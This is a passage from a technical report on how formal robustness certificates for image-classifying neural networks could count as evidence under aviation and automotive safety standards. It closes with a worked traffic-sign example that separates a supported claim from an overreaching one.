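EASA's objectives leave the choice of method largely to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use. An applicant who wanted credit for a certificate would therefore have to justify the norm, the radius and the verifier.

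The main industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

The first issue of the draft standard is limited to supervised networks that stop learning before deployment, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It also excludes any use above development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels. Paul and colleagues class failure of their runway alignment system as catastrophic, so the system needs level A and would fall outside the standard however good its certificates were.

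The first issue also excludes information security, and therefore deliberate attacks on the camera's data, the threat that certificates address best. EUROCAE plans a separate report on security.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has put more emphasis on individual applications. It uses issue papers to record what each project has to demonstrate, and draws on that experience to develop wider policy. An applicant in the United States would probably have to agree with the FAA on the role of a certificate for each project.

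No approved aircraft or road vehicle is publicly known to have relied on a pixel-norm certificate. ForMuLA was a research demonstration, and EASA has only partly applied its own guidance to the example camera systems for landing and taxiing in its *Concept Paper*.

The first applicant would also have to justify trust in the verifier. If a verification tool replaces a check and nobody verifies its output, aviation standards require engineers to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough. EASA proposes the same principle for AI-based tools. Qualifying a current verifier could be difficult, given the wrong results in the 2026 verification competition. Verifiers that output checkable proofs would make this easier, because engineers could concentrate on qualifying the proof checker.

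### Road vehicles and general AI standards

Carmakers use ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian against low sun. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A certificate could help with sensor noise or mild image compression, but the developer would first have to show that the real disturbances stay within the certified radius. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

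General AI standards address proofs more directly. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It includes criteria for stability and discusses solvers and abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval bounds. According to ISO/IEC, a draft of a related standard, ISO/IEC 42119-3, also describes formal verification as a way to demonstrate robustness.

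These standards can support the choice of method, but an engineer still has to choose which input changes to cover. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". That wording would fit a pixel ball, a range of camera angles or a range of brightness. EASA's definition is more specific because it uses a norm, but it doesn't specify which norm or how large δ should be.

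The two industries also use different vocabulary. ISO/IEC tends to include both ordinary and adverse inputs under robustness, as Galibert and colleagues observe, while EASA uses separate terms for them. The same certificate could therefore appear as evidence of robustness in a car's safety case and of stability in an aircraft's. An assessor in either industry needs to see the certificate's norm, radius and images as well as the term used.

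### A supported claim and an overreaching one

Suppose a network reads traffic signs from fixed crops of 32 by 32 pixels. Like Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network, it has a true certified accuracy of at least 64.8% at an L∞ radius of 2 grey levels, with 95% confidence.

Engineers also photograph the same scenes repeatedly and establish that, in 99.9% of repeats, no value that reaches the network changes by more than 2 grey levels. If the noise follows a bell curve, its standard deviation must be at most about 0.27 grey levels for this to hold. Subtracting the other 0.1% leaves 64.7%.

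| Supported claim | Overreaching claim |
|---|---|
| With 95% confidence, on at least 64.7% of sign images from the declared conditions, the network names the sign correctly and would still do so if the camera recorded the same scene again with different noise. | The network is formally verified as robust, so it recognises traffic signs reliably throughout its ODD. |

The supported claim depends on several assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence:

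- The test images are independent, correctly labelled and representative of the declared conditions. Galibert and colleagues found that existing methods for judging whether data are representative give imprecise results and need expert analysis.
- The noise measurements cover the temperatures and light levels in the ODD, including the darkest scenes.
- The crop stays in the same place when the noise changes.
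- The certificates remain valid for the deployed network after conversion and rounding.
- The verifier's proofs are correct.

Stronger versions of these assumptions would not be nearly enough to support the overreaching claim. In aviation, a reader could take "robust" to include fog and snow. The certificates cover these conditions only if the test images contain them, and even then they cover only small changes to those images. "Throughout its ODD" extends a result about roughly two thirds of images to all of them. "Reliably" implies a low error rate on the road, which the engineers have not shown.

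An assessor could accept the supported claim as partial evidence for an objective like IMP-09. Engineers would still have to test the network on noisy versions of the remaining images, up to 35.3% of the total, and find separate evidence for an objective like IMP-10.
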